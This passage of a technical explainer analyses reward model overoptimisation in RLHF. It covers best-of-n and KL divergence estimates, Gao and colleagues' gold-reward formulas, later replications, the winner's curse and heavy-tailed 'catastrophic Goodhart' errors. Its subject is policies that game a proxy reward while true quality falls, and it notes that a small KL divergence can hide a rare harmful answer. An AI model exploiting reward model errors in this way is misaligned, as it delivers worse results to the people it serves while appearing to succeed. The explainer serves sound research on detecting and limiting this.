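where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Every subset is itself a fair sample of n responses, so the estimate is unbiased.

Suppose a pool of four responses, in order of rising proxy reward, has gold rewards of 2, 5, 6 and 3. Of the six possible pairs, the second response has the higher proxy reward in one, the third in two and the fourth in three, so the estimate for n = 2 is (5 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 3)/6 = 4.33. Of the four possible subsets of three, the third response has the highest proxy reward in one and the fourth in the other three, so the estimate for n = 3 is (6 + 3 × 3)/4 = 3.75. The estimate for n = 1 is the plain average, 4.0, and the estimate for n = 4 is the gold reward of the top response, 3.0, so the same four responses give the whole curve from n = 1 to n = 4.

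At n = N the estimate for each prompt rests on a single response, so the right-hand end of the curve is reliable only with many prompts. Neighbouring points also share most of their data, so the curve can look smooth even when the estimates are quite uncertain. The estimate is unbiased only for the measure used as the gold reward. For this measure, the WebGPT team used a second reward model trained on separate data, which predicted human preference well up to n = 64. They expected its predictions to be too optimistic for large enough n, because selection would eventually exploit the second model too.

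### Measuring a trained policy

Reinforcement learning has no formula for KL divergence like the one in n for best-of-n sampling, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples. They draw responses from the trained policy and average the log of the ratio between each response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the initial policy. For a language model, the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens.

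The earlier policy produces A 90% of the time, and the reference policy produces it half the time. Each sampled A contributes log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 to the KL estimate, and each B contributes log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. Ten samples with nine As average 0.37 nats, which is the true divergence. Ten samples with eight As average only 0.15, and ten As average 0.59. A small sample can give a negative estimate, although the true divergence is never below zero.

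*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces this noise with Rao-Blackwellisation, a standard statistical technique. At each position in a sampled response, the method averages the log-ratio over all possible next tokens instead of using only the token the policy sampled. This keeps the estimate unbiased and lowers its variance. If A and B were single tokens, one sample would give exactly 0.37.

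Training can penalise the KL divergence incorrectly even when the divergence is estimated correctly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares four ways of building a KL penalty into reinforcement learning. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward is the only one that gives the right gradient on average. Two of the other three made training unstable or caused it to collapse. Two runs with the same β can therefore have different penalties, so measuring the final divergence is safer than inferring it from the settings.

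Papers may report KL divergence per token, per answer or per episode, so their figures aren't always directly comparable. A policy that averages 0.05 nats per token from its initial model is 10 nats from it over a 200-token answer. *WebGPT* reports stopping reinforcement learning at 10.5, 6.8 and about 12 nats for its small, medium and large models, but those totals cover a whole episode, including the model's searches as well as its answer.

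The value also depends on the direction of the divergence. The usual measure, often called reverse KL, averages over the optimised policy's responses. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses and puts the reference policy's probability in the numerator of the ratio. In the example with A and B, reverse KL is 0.37 nats and forward KL is 0.51. The gap is much larger for best-of-n sampling. Mroueh gives forward KL an upper bound of n − 1 − log n, which is 58.8 nats at n = 64, compared with 3.17 for reverse KL.

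Forward KL is so large because best-of-64 almost never produces some responses that the reference policy produces often. Half of the reference policy's responses fall below its median reward, and best-of-64 returns one of those with probability 1/2^64. Reverse KL barely reflects their absence, because missing responses don't appear in its average. A policy that discards half of its responses and keeps the others in proportion has a reverse KL of only 0.69 nats. A small reverse KL is therefore weak evidence that the model has kept its variety, though Beirami and colleagues take it to mean that the model has largely kept its original capabilities.

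### Best-of-n against the tilted policy

The tilted policy gets the highest average proxy reward possible at a given KL divergence, so it is the natural standard for judging best-of-n sampling. Sampling from it directly is impractical because, as Khalaf and colleagues explain, choosing one token would require summing over every possible continuation of the text so far.

Best-of-n comes remarkably close to it when the aim is to win comparisons. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) works out the highest win rate any policy can reach at each KL divergence, again assuming that individual responses are rare. At 0.64 nats, the maximum is 80.4% and best-of-4 achieves 80.0%. At 1.84 nats, the difference between the maximum and best-of-16 is about a hundredth of a percentage point. (Khalaf and colleagues' Best-of-Poisson, which randomises the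 number of draws, comes within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy at equal reward.)

The gap is larger for average scores, because a tilted policy gives extra weight to exceptionally high ones. Mroueh proves that if scores under the reference policy have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no method can raise the average by more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations. This is one reason researchers often plot reward against the square root of KL divergence. When scores are normally distributed, the tilted policy reaches this limit. At 5.91 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-1,000, the tilted policy gains 3.44 standard deviations and best-of-1,000 gains 3.24. Best-of-4 gains 1.03, compared with a limit of 1.13 at its KL divergence.

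Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) showed in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the best-of-n policy approaches the tilted policy as responses get longer, if n = e^Δ, where Δ is the tilted policy's KL divergence. They first proved that any policy with nearly the tilted policy's reward, and no greater KL divergence, must be close to the tilted policy. They then showed that best-of-n with this n meets both conditions as responses get longer.

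That result assumes that the model chooses each token independently and that the reward is a sum of separate token rewards, neither of which is true of real language models and reward models. The number of draws also has to grow exponentially with response length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token answer would need e^50 draws, or about 5 × 10^21. The theorem shows that the divergence between the two policies goes to zero when divided by response length, so the total divergence could still grow.

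Yang and colleagues also got more reassuring results from a numerical check that used randomly generated distributions over single outcomes and up to 1,000 draws. Best-of-n was never more than 0.01 nats from the tilted policy when there were more than 1,000 possible outcomes, and stayed less than 0.5 nats away when there were fewer than ten. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines whether the equivalence holds without the independence assumption, when tokens come from a Markov chain and each depends on those just before it.

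Mroueh's bound for finite n and rewards between −M and M is too loose to be useful. It contains the factor e^(2M/λ), where λ is the penalty strength that places the tilted policy log n nats from the reference policy. That distance requires 2M/λ to be at least log n, so the factor is at least n. At n = 1,000 the bound exceeds 270 nats, although the best-of-n and tilted policies are both within 7 nats of the reference policy.

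All these comparisons score policies by proxy reward, but being nearly optimal for a flawed proxy doesn't guarantee a high true reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) allows the proxy to be wrong and bounds how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best possible. For best-of-n, the bound depends on the reward model's largest error on any response, however rare. Soft best-of-n chooses among the n candidates at random, with odds that favour high scores, and its bound depends on an average that gives large errors less influence. That bound also has an extra term because soft best-of-n doesn't always take the top response. These are upper bounds, so they show when soft best-of-n has the better guarantee, which may differ from when it has the better results.

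### Why equal KL does not mean equal optimisation

Two policies can be equally far from the reference policy but gain different amounts of reward. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with "rewind-and-repeat", which keeps drawing until a response passes a fixed score. At a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, best-of-4 has a win rate of 80% and rewind-and-repeat has one of 73.5%. Rewind-and-repeat needs only 1.9 draws on average, rather than four, so it can still be the better choice when computing power is limited.

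A policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can also grow without any gain in reward. Suppose the reference policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and the reward model scores both openings the same. A policy that always opens with "Certainly" has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats and the same reward. Ten independent changes of this kind add up to 6.9 nats, more than best-of-1,000 sampling produces, without changing the proxy or gold reward. Reinforcement learning can introduce such changes by accident as it adjusts the weights.

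A small KL divergence can still allow a large change in behavior. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely, because the response has to appear among the n draws. If the reference policy produces some harmful answer once in a million tries, best-of-1,000 produces it at most once in a thousand. A trained policy doesn't have this limit, so with the same KL divergence as best-of-1,000, 5.91 nats, it could give that answer 48% of the time and leave the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged. Averaging over prompts can hide even larger changes, since a policy that is 500 nats from the reference on one prompt in a hundred and unchanged on the rest averages 5 nats.

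Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, and its distance from that policy grows roughly as log n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. The two methods looked more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward.

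KL divergence is much more useful within a single method. When Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

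## What happens to true quality as the proxy reward is pushed up?

True quality usually improves at first, because a reward model that has learned anything useful tends to score better responses higher. The gains then shrink, and in many experiments quality peaks and falls while proxy reward keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues measured this curve and fitted a formula to it, and many later studies use their set-up.

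The 6-billion-parameter gold reward model that labelled the comparisons came from the InstructGPT project. It always marked the response with the higher gold reward as preferred, so the labels had none of the noise that human annotators add. The team set aside a tenth of the 100,000 pairs to check the proxies, and dropped two extra proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because they did little better than chance. The team also shifted all scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold reward to a variance of one, so a gold reward of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

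One of their test questions was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As n grew, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected these answers:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
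| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The selected answer's proxy reward cannot fall as the pool grows, because the earlier candidates stay in it. Its gold reward can rise or fall. In one example, best-of-10 returns the right answer, but best-of-100 replaces it with a wrong one about a tornado. Gold reward rarely follows a clean trend on a single question, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

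### Two formulas for the curve

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the average gold reward. They fitted one formula to each method:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises early on, and β sets how quickly the gains wear off. (This β is a fitted coefficient and has nothing to do with the β that sets the strength of a KL penalty.)

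The team chose these formulas by trying several, not by deriving them from a theory, so the best evidence for them is how well they predict new data. The team settled on the best-of-n formula when it had results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula still held. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from low to high KL divergence, but this was a weaker test because the team had chosen the formula after seeing the high-KL data. The team never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which grows roughly linearly with d, but a linear formula predicted it poorly.

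The formulas give the position and height of each peak. For best-of-n sampling, the slope of R is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which reaches zero at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd

If α is 1 (an invented value) and β is 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws. Doubling β to 0.4 halves the peak reward to 0.625 and moves the peak to d = 1.25, which corresponds to 1.56 nats, or about 12 draws.

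| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, β = 0.2 | Gold reward, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.57 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

A developer who assumed β = 0.2 when it was really 0.4 would draw 1,400 responses per prompt and get no better true quality than from drawing one. The opposite mistake, drawing 12 when 1,400 would be best, loses a quarter of the possible gain but avoids over 99% of the sampling. When β is unknown, a small n is the safer choice.

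Reinforcement learning is even more sensitive to the coefficients, because the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1, gold reward peaks at 1.79 at 20 nats for β = 0.4, and at 1.36 at 7.4 nats for β = 0.5. The coefficients of the two formulas aren't comparable, so these numbers don't show that one method beats the other. Reinforcement learning does decline more gently after its peak. Whatever α and β are, best-of-n sampling loses its whole gain at four times the peak KL divergence, while reinforcement learning loses it at e², or about 7.4, times.

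The reinforcement learning formula can't be right close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, it exceeds Mroueh's limit for light-tailed rewards, √2 × d standard deviations, when the KL divergence is below about 0.13 nats. Gao and colleagues knew of the problem, but replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the initial slope finite, made the formula extrapolate much worse.

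### Bigger reward models and more data

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, larger proxies had smaller β, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. The coefficients changed roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, which let the team predict the peak for proxies of different sizes. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, so a larger proxy did little to speed up the early gains but made them last longer.

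More comparisons helped too, but less predictably, and Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the coefficients depended on the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance, which corresponds to a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Adding new comparisons helped, but repeating old ones barely did. Validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000.

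Validation loss may be a poor guide to a proxy's robustness. One team hypothesised that proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their mix of model size and data. They found weak support for this, but later results count against it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and reward models with similar accuracy led to different results.

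The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but gained less from optimisation. The gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both, though one might have expected the more capable policy to exploit the proxy faster. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### What the KL penalty did

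Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They also tested penalties of various strengths, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. Penalised runs settled at some KL divergence from the reference policy. Whatever the penalty's strength, their gold reward there matched that of an unpenalised run at the same divergence, so the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. It did raise the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which left penalised runs with a larger gap between proxy and gold.

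If that holds generally, a developer could drop the penalty, save copies of the policy during training and pick the one with the highest gold reward. But the researchers warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the training algorithm's settings), and they had mostly kept PPO's defaults. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This limit slowed the drift from the reference policy and, for reasons the researchers did not know, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

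### How far can a given dataset take a policy?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) address the question of data, which Gao's team left open, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They propose that the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows.

Their theory describes a large stock of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response has a probability p of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. Annotators compare M pairs, which somebody has chosen without knowing the rewards, and the policy uses the results to pick a suitable response. It may be at most K nats from a reference policy that ignores rewards. Its average gain then satisfies

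gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit in terms of K comes from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the log of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Let f be t × (reward − mean), for some positive number t. The reference policy ignores rewards, so the reward of its choice is an ordinary normal draw, and the log term is at most t²σ²/2. This gives

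t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which minimizes the right-hand side, gives gain ≤ σ√(2K), the same upper bound that Mroueh found.

The limit in terms of M comes from counting. M pairs contain at most 2M different responses. The data carry no information about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The policy's average gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, the gain from the best suitable response among those compared (or zero, if none of them is above the mean). To bound Z, replace the maximum with a sum: e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × (reward − mean)) over the suitable responses that annotators compared. There are at most 2pM of these on average, and each term averages e^(t²σ²/2). The average of e^(tZ) is therefore at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2), and taking logs gives

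t × gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t finishes the proof. The proof holds however the developer trains the proxy, even if the labels are noisy. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that compares every pair among roughly √(2M) responses and comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when M and K are large.

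Because of the logarithm, more data raises the ceiling slowly. If one response in a hundred suits a given prompt, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.3 standard deviations, and 500 times as many (300,000) allow at most 4.2. With 600 comparisons, the ceiling also stops rising at 2.6 nats, or about 34 draws.

### Testing the square root

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n, then fitted a + b × f(M) to ten such peaks, trying several functions for f.

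For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M, so returns to data clearly diminish fast. But log M explained 99.0%, and the researchers' significance test found no significant difference between it and √log M (p = 1.000). When they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted this proxy slightly better than √log M (95.4% against 95.1%). √log M did significantly better than log M only for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, and only by a small margin. With the 4-billion-parameter proxy and a tilted policy, for example, √log M explained 97.0% of the variation and log M explained 96.3%.

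Much of the difficulty in telling the two curves apart comes from the range of M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range √(log M) is nearly linear in log M. If the two curves are scaled to agree at both ends, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. Fitting the constants a and b does this scaling, although the theory has no free constant a. Distinguishing the curves would take far more data or much less noise.

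The theory is also stated in terms of the number of comparisons, but the experiment varied the number of prompts as well. The team increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. In the four prompts that the team examined, the gold rewards were skewed rather than normally distributed, with the longer tail on the side of bad responses.

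The results cast some doubt on Gao's threshold of 2,000 comparisons. A smooth curve fits so well from 600 comparisons upwards that a flat stretch at the start seems unlikely. Perhaps the pretrained models of 2026 need fewer examples to learn the task.

A more basic limitation is that the theory contains no overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in step with log(pM), because faster growth risks overoptimising. Yet the proxy in their theory scores each response by its expected gold reward, given all the comparisons, so every policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward. Allowing more KL divergence only widens the choice of policies, so the best expected gold reward can level off but never fall. A real reward model doesn't guarantee this. The fits to the experiments don't cover the decline either, since they use only the height of each peak, not where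 it occurs or what happens after it. The law is best read as an upper limit on the gold reward achievable with a given amount of data, and Gao's formulas remain the description of the decline.

### Does the decline recur?

Later studies have found the same decline with newer models and other kinds of reward. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the experiment with open models. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained with PPO, in most cases with eight random seeds. In the first round of training, gold reward became negative beyond about 200 nats.

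They also tried a remedy that Gao's team had analysed on paper, which is to collect new comparisons and retrain the proxy between rounds. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with the same α and β every time. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and together they gain

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The last term is a bonus of βd log k. In the invented example with β = 0.4, four rounds would more than double the gold reward at 20 nats. Wolf and colleagues found that proxy and gold drew closer over four rounds, with most of the improvement in the first three. But they got their best results by restarting from the reference policy each round, whereas the formula assumes that each round continues from the last. When they continued from the last policy, average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Those runs had already passed their peak, which the formula's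 short steps are meant to avoid, so they don't refute the idea. However, the assumption that α and β stay the same looks doubtful.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write short stories. Their proxies were language models that read two stories and named the better one, and their gold judge was a larger model of the same kind, with 32 billion parameters. They reported quality as Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In one run, the policy's rating by its own proxy rose from 1,808 to 1,971 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The later policy should win 72% of comparisons against the earlier one according to the proxy's ratings, but only 15% according to the gold ratings.

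That run, one of the worse ones, used a proxy that reasons before giving a verdict. Policies trained with such proxies lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with proxies that answered immediately. Larger proxies generally helped, as in Gao's experiments, even when the proxy was already bigger than the policy. Accuracy was again a poor predictor of policy quality. One proxy agreed with the gold judge on 82.3% of test pairs, but an earlier checkpoint that agreed on only 79.2% produced a better policy.

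Policy size had a less reassuring effect than in Gao's work. With a reasoning proxy, gold reward peaked at around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for the 4-billion one, while the smaller policies were still near their best at the end. With proxies that answered without reasoning first, larger policies did better. Raychev and colleagues measured optimization in training steps and Gao's team measured it in KL divergence, so the two findings may not conflict.

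Rewards built from written checklists follow the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score of a policy trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600, the proxy score had risen to 72% and the gold score had fallen about three points. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell by 22 points, so the loss from training too long evidently varies a great deal.

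Gold reward doesn't always decline within the range that people test. *APLOT* (2025), which proposes a new way to train reward models, reports a best-of-n test in which gold reward rose steadily over the whole range of KL divergence. The method's inventors ran this test themselves, and gold reward could still start to fall at a larger n than they tried.

Gao's reinforcement learning formula has also fitted other data, including some it was not designed for. *RePO* (2025) applied it with d as the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses, and with GPT-4's win rate in place of gold reward, and found a good match. But a curve with two adjustable constants and a single hump will fit many things that rise and then fall, so a good fit to data already collected is weak evidence for this particular formula. Gao's advance prediction to 60,000 draws was a much harder test,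 but it covers only best-of-n sampling.

### The limits of a model as the judge

Most of these curves measure quality with a second reward model, the gold model, which is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size difference imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. The difference makes the proxy imperfect relative to the gold model, but the gold model can still be wrong. In the riddle, it gave the pothole answer, selected from 30,000 draws, the highest reward of all, 0.55. It gave the sponge answer, selected from ten, 0.48, though most people would have preferred that answer.

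Gold and proxy models can also share mistakes, which makes the gold reward curve overstate true quality. Both were GPT-3 models in the experiments by Gao et al., who acknowledged that correlation between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to real settings. The curve could also understate quality late in optimisation, when the gold model is scoring text unlike anything it was trained on and part of a fall in gold reward could come from its own errors. Human judges saw the same rise and fall in the summaries of Stiennon et al., so the general shape isn't an artefact of using a model as the gold standard, though the position of the peak may well be.

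Raychev and colleagues trained their gold judge on votes for stories that people had posted to Reddit. It agreed with 79% of held-out vote results, but nobody measured its agreement with readers on stories written by the policies. The team also tried a second, larger judge on 80 pairs of stories. Each pair compared the best policy trained with an instant-answer proxy against the best one trained with a reasoning proxy. Based on the gold ratings, the instant-answer policy should have won about 69% of the pairs with 4-billion-parameter proxies and 82% of those with 14-billion-parameter proxies. The second judge preferred it in 17 of 40 and 25 of 40. The gold figures are probably inflated because each policy was chosen at its gold peak, and 40 pairs is a small sample. Still, changing the judge removed most of the advantage, even though both judges came from the same family of models.

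Gold judges of this kind also rate responses to one prompt at a time, so they can miss faults that only show across many responses. In one setting of the second judge's test, 94% of the stories from the instant-answer side opened with the same line. Anyone using the model regularly would notice the repetition, but a reader of a single story wouldn't, and the gold rating didn't reflect it.

Tasks with checkable answers don't need a gold model. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) counted how often best-of-n sampling picked a correct answer, using public sets of 32 responses per prompt on five tasks and a range of learned reward models. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate experiment with 256 answers per maths problem, the clear failure came from a reward model that scored answers without being given the question. Its accuracy peaked at n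 = 4 and was six percentage points lower at n = 256. When the same reward model was given the question, its accuracy showed no statistically significant decline.

This result is reassuring for anyone who samples a few dozen answers to a maths problem. It is consistent with Gao's results, because best-of-32 is only 2.5 nats from the reference policy, and with a decent proxy true quality may peak much further out. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of responses in the pool. If a reward model is wrong only about the thousandth of responses it scores highest, best-of-32 selects one of them about 3% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time.

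## Why does true quality fall instead of levelling off?

If a reward model's errors are unrelated to response quality, harder optimisation usually keeps improving the responses, though by less than the proxy reward suggests. Gold reward falls only if some errors are enormous or the errors tend to favour worse responses.

### The winner's curse

Khalaf and colleagues apply the winner's curse, an idea from economics, to best-of-n sampling. When bidders in an auction have to estimate what an item is worth, the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated it. Similarly, the highest scorer out of a hundred responses is probably good, but the reward model has probably also overrated it.

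Suppose again that the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent normal error, and that gold reward and error each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy reward then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected response has an average proxy reward of 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Half of this, or 1.77, is gold reward.

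| n | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Gold reward never falls in this table, and a worse reward model only slows its rise. If the error had nine times the variance of the gold reward, best-of-100 would reach a proxy reward of 7.93 and a gold reward of 0.79. Gold reward also rises almost in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so β in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula would be close to zero. The winner's curse therefore explains why proxy reward overstates gold reward, but the clearly positive β they measured must have another cause.

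Gold reward can't fall as n grows if the error is independent of quality and the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for normal, uniform and logistic errors. With such errors, a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward.

### Rare but enormous errors

Now suppose a reward model scores 999 responses in 1,000 perfectly and adds 1,000 points to the remaining one, regardless of its quality. Quality is still normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

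| n | Average gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.52 |
| 150 | 2.29 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 |

With 150 draws, the pool has a 14% chance of containing an overrated response. With 3,000 draws the chance is 95%, and any overrated response outscores every accurately scored one. The pool then contains about three overrated responses on average, so the result is not much better than picking the best of three. With 10,000 draws there are about ten, and because their errors are all the same size, the proxy reward ranks those ten correctly and gold reward rises again.

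If the errors varied widely in size, selection would tend to pick the response with the largest error, and this recovery might never come. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse heavy-tailed errors, where the share of errors above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. They consider a developer who accepts only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than the gold reward (and satisfy a mild regularity condition), then raising the threshold eventually brings the average gold reward back to that of the reference policy, even though the developer discards nearly every response.

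A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. Kwa and colleagues prove that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. To construct one, choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. Leave the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. These responses score at least t each, so they add about c points or more to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

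(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(score > t)]

Suppose a share 1/x³ of the reference policy's responses scores above x, so one in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time gains about 15 points on average, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. A policy that produces responses scoring above a million once in 100,000 tries also gains about 15 points, but its divergence is just 0.0003 nats. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 15 points would require a divergence of at least 112.5 nats.

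The penalty depends on how fast the logarithm grows relative to the threshold t. For the 1/x³ tail, the logarithm grows like log t, so dividing by t sends the penalty to zero. For an exponential tail, it grows like t, so the penalty approaches a constant. For a normal tail, it grows like t², so the penalty increases with t.

A policy this close to the reference policy can't have much higher true quality. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if gold reward is light-tailed, its average must return to the reference policy's average as KL divergence goes to zero. They call a huge proxy reward with no true improvement "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is a little misleading, because under the theorem the optimisation is wasted rather than harmful.

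The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary fixed penalty, the proxy reward and the KL divergence are both more likely to grow. They worry more about set-ups that hold KL divergence at a target value. In these set-ups, a policy can make its rare exploits more extreme and offset the extra divergence by letting ordinary responses get worse. Their argument is informal, and they did not test it by training a model.

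Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are independent of quality. The tilted policy's multiplier, e^(proxy reward/β), splits into

e^(quality/β) × e^(error/β)

Because error and quality are independent, the factor e^(error/β) doesn't change which levels of quality the tilted policy favours. Some of the KL divergence goes towards selecting for error, but lowering β still raises average quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that average quality rises without limit if quality has no upper limit. This holds even for the reward model with 1,000-point errors, because those errors are bounded. Best-of-n sampling loses quality between 150 and 3,000 draws, but the tilted policy never loses quality as β falls. If the error is heavy-tailed, the average of e^(error/β) is infinite, so the tilted policy doesn't exist.

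### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters. Starling's scores for 16,000 passages by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. The smaller model's scores for random token sequences also looked roughly normal. An outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens harder to interpret, but they were still compatible with a light tail.

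Random sampling rarely finds the most extreme responses, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence they found scored only 2.24 and was extremely unlikely under the Llama model, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy. Its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points, so exploiting this sequence would not produce a catastrophic result.

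This is decent evidence that those two models have light tails over the range the samples cover. A sample of 16,000 reaches about as far into the tail as best-of-16,000 sampling, or 8.7 nats, and reinforcement learning often goes further. The search was also far from exhaustive, since there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The researchers measured scores rather than errors, but they argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors could produce light-tailed scores only if another heavy tail cancelled them out.

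If Kwa and colleagues are right, heavy tails don't explain the falls in true quality that Gao's team observed. Kwa's team thinks it more likely that the errors depended on quality, but allows that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Independent errors can't make best-of-n worse than one draw

Even with heavy tails, independent errors can't make true quality lower under best-of-n sampling than under the reference policy. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n × u^(n−1), which increases with the response's rank u.

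Take a good response and a bad one, and add the same error to both. The good one scores higher and gets the larger multiplier. If errors are independent of quality, both responses face the same distribution of errors, so the good one also gets the larger multiplier on average. In symbols,

average gold reward after selection = average before selection + Cov(gold reward, multiplier)

and the covariance can't be negative. The same argument covers the tilted policy, when it exists, and any other method that reweights responses in favour of higher scores. It makes no assumption about the size or shape of the errors.

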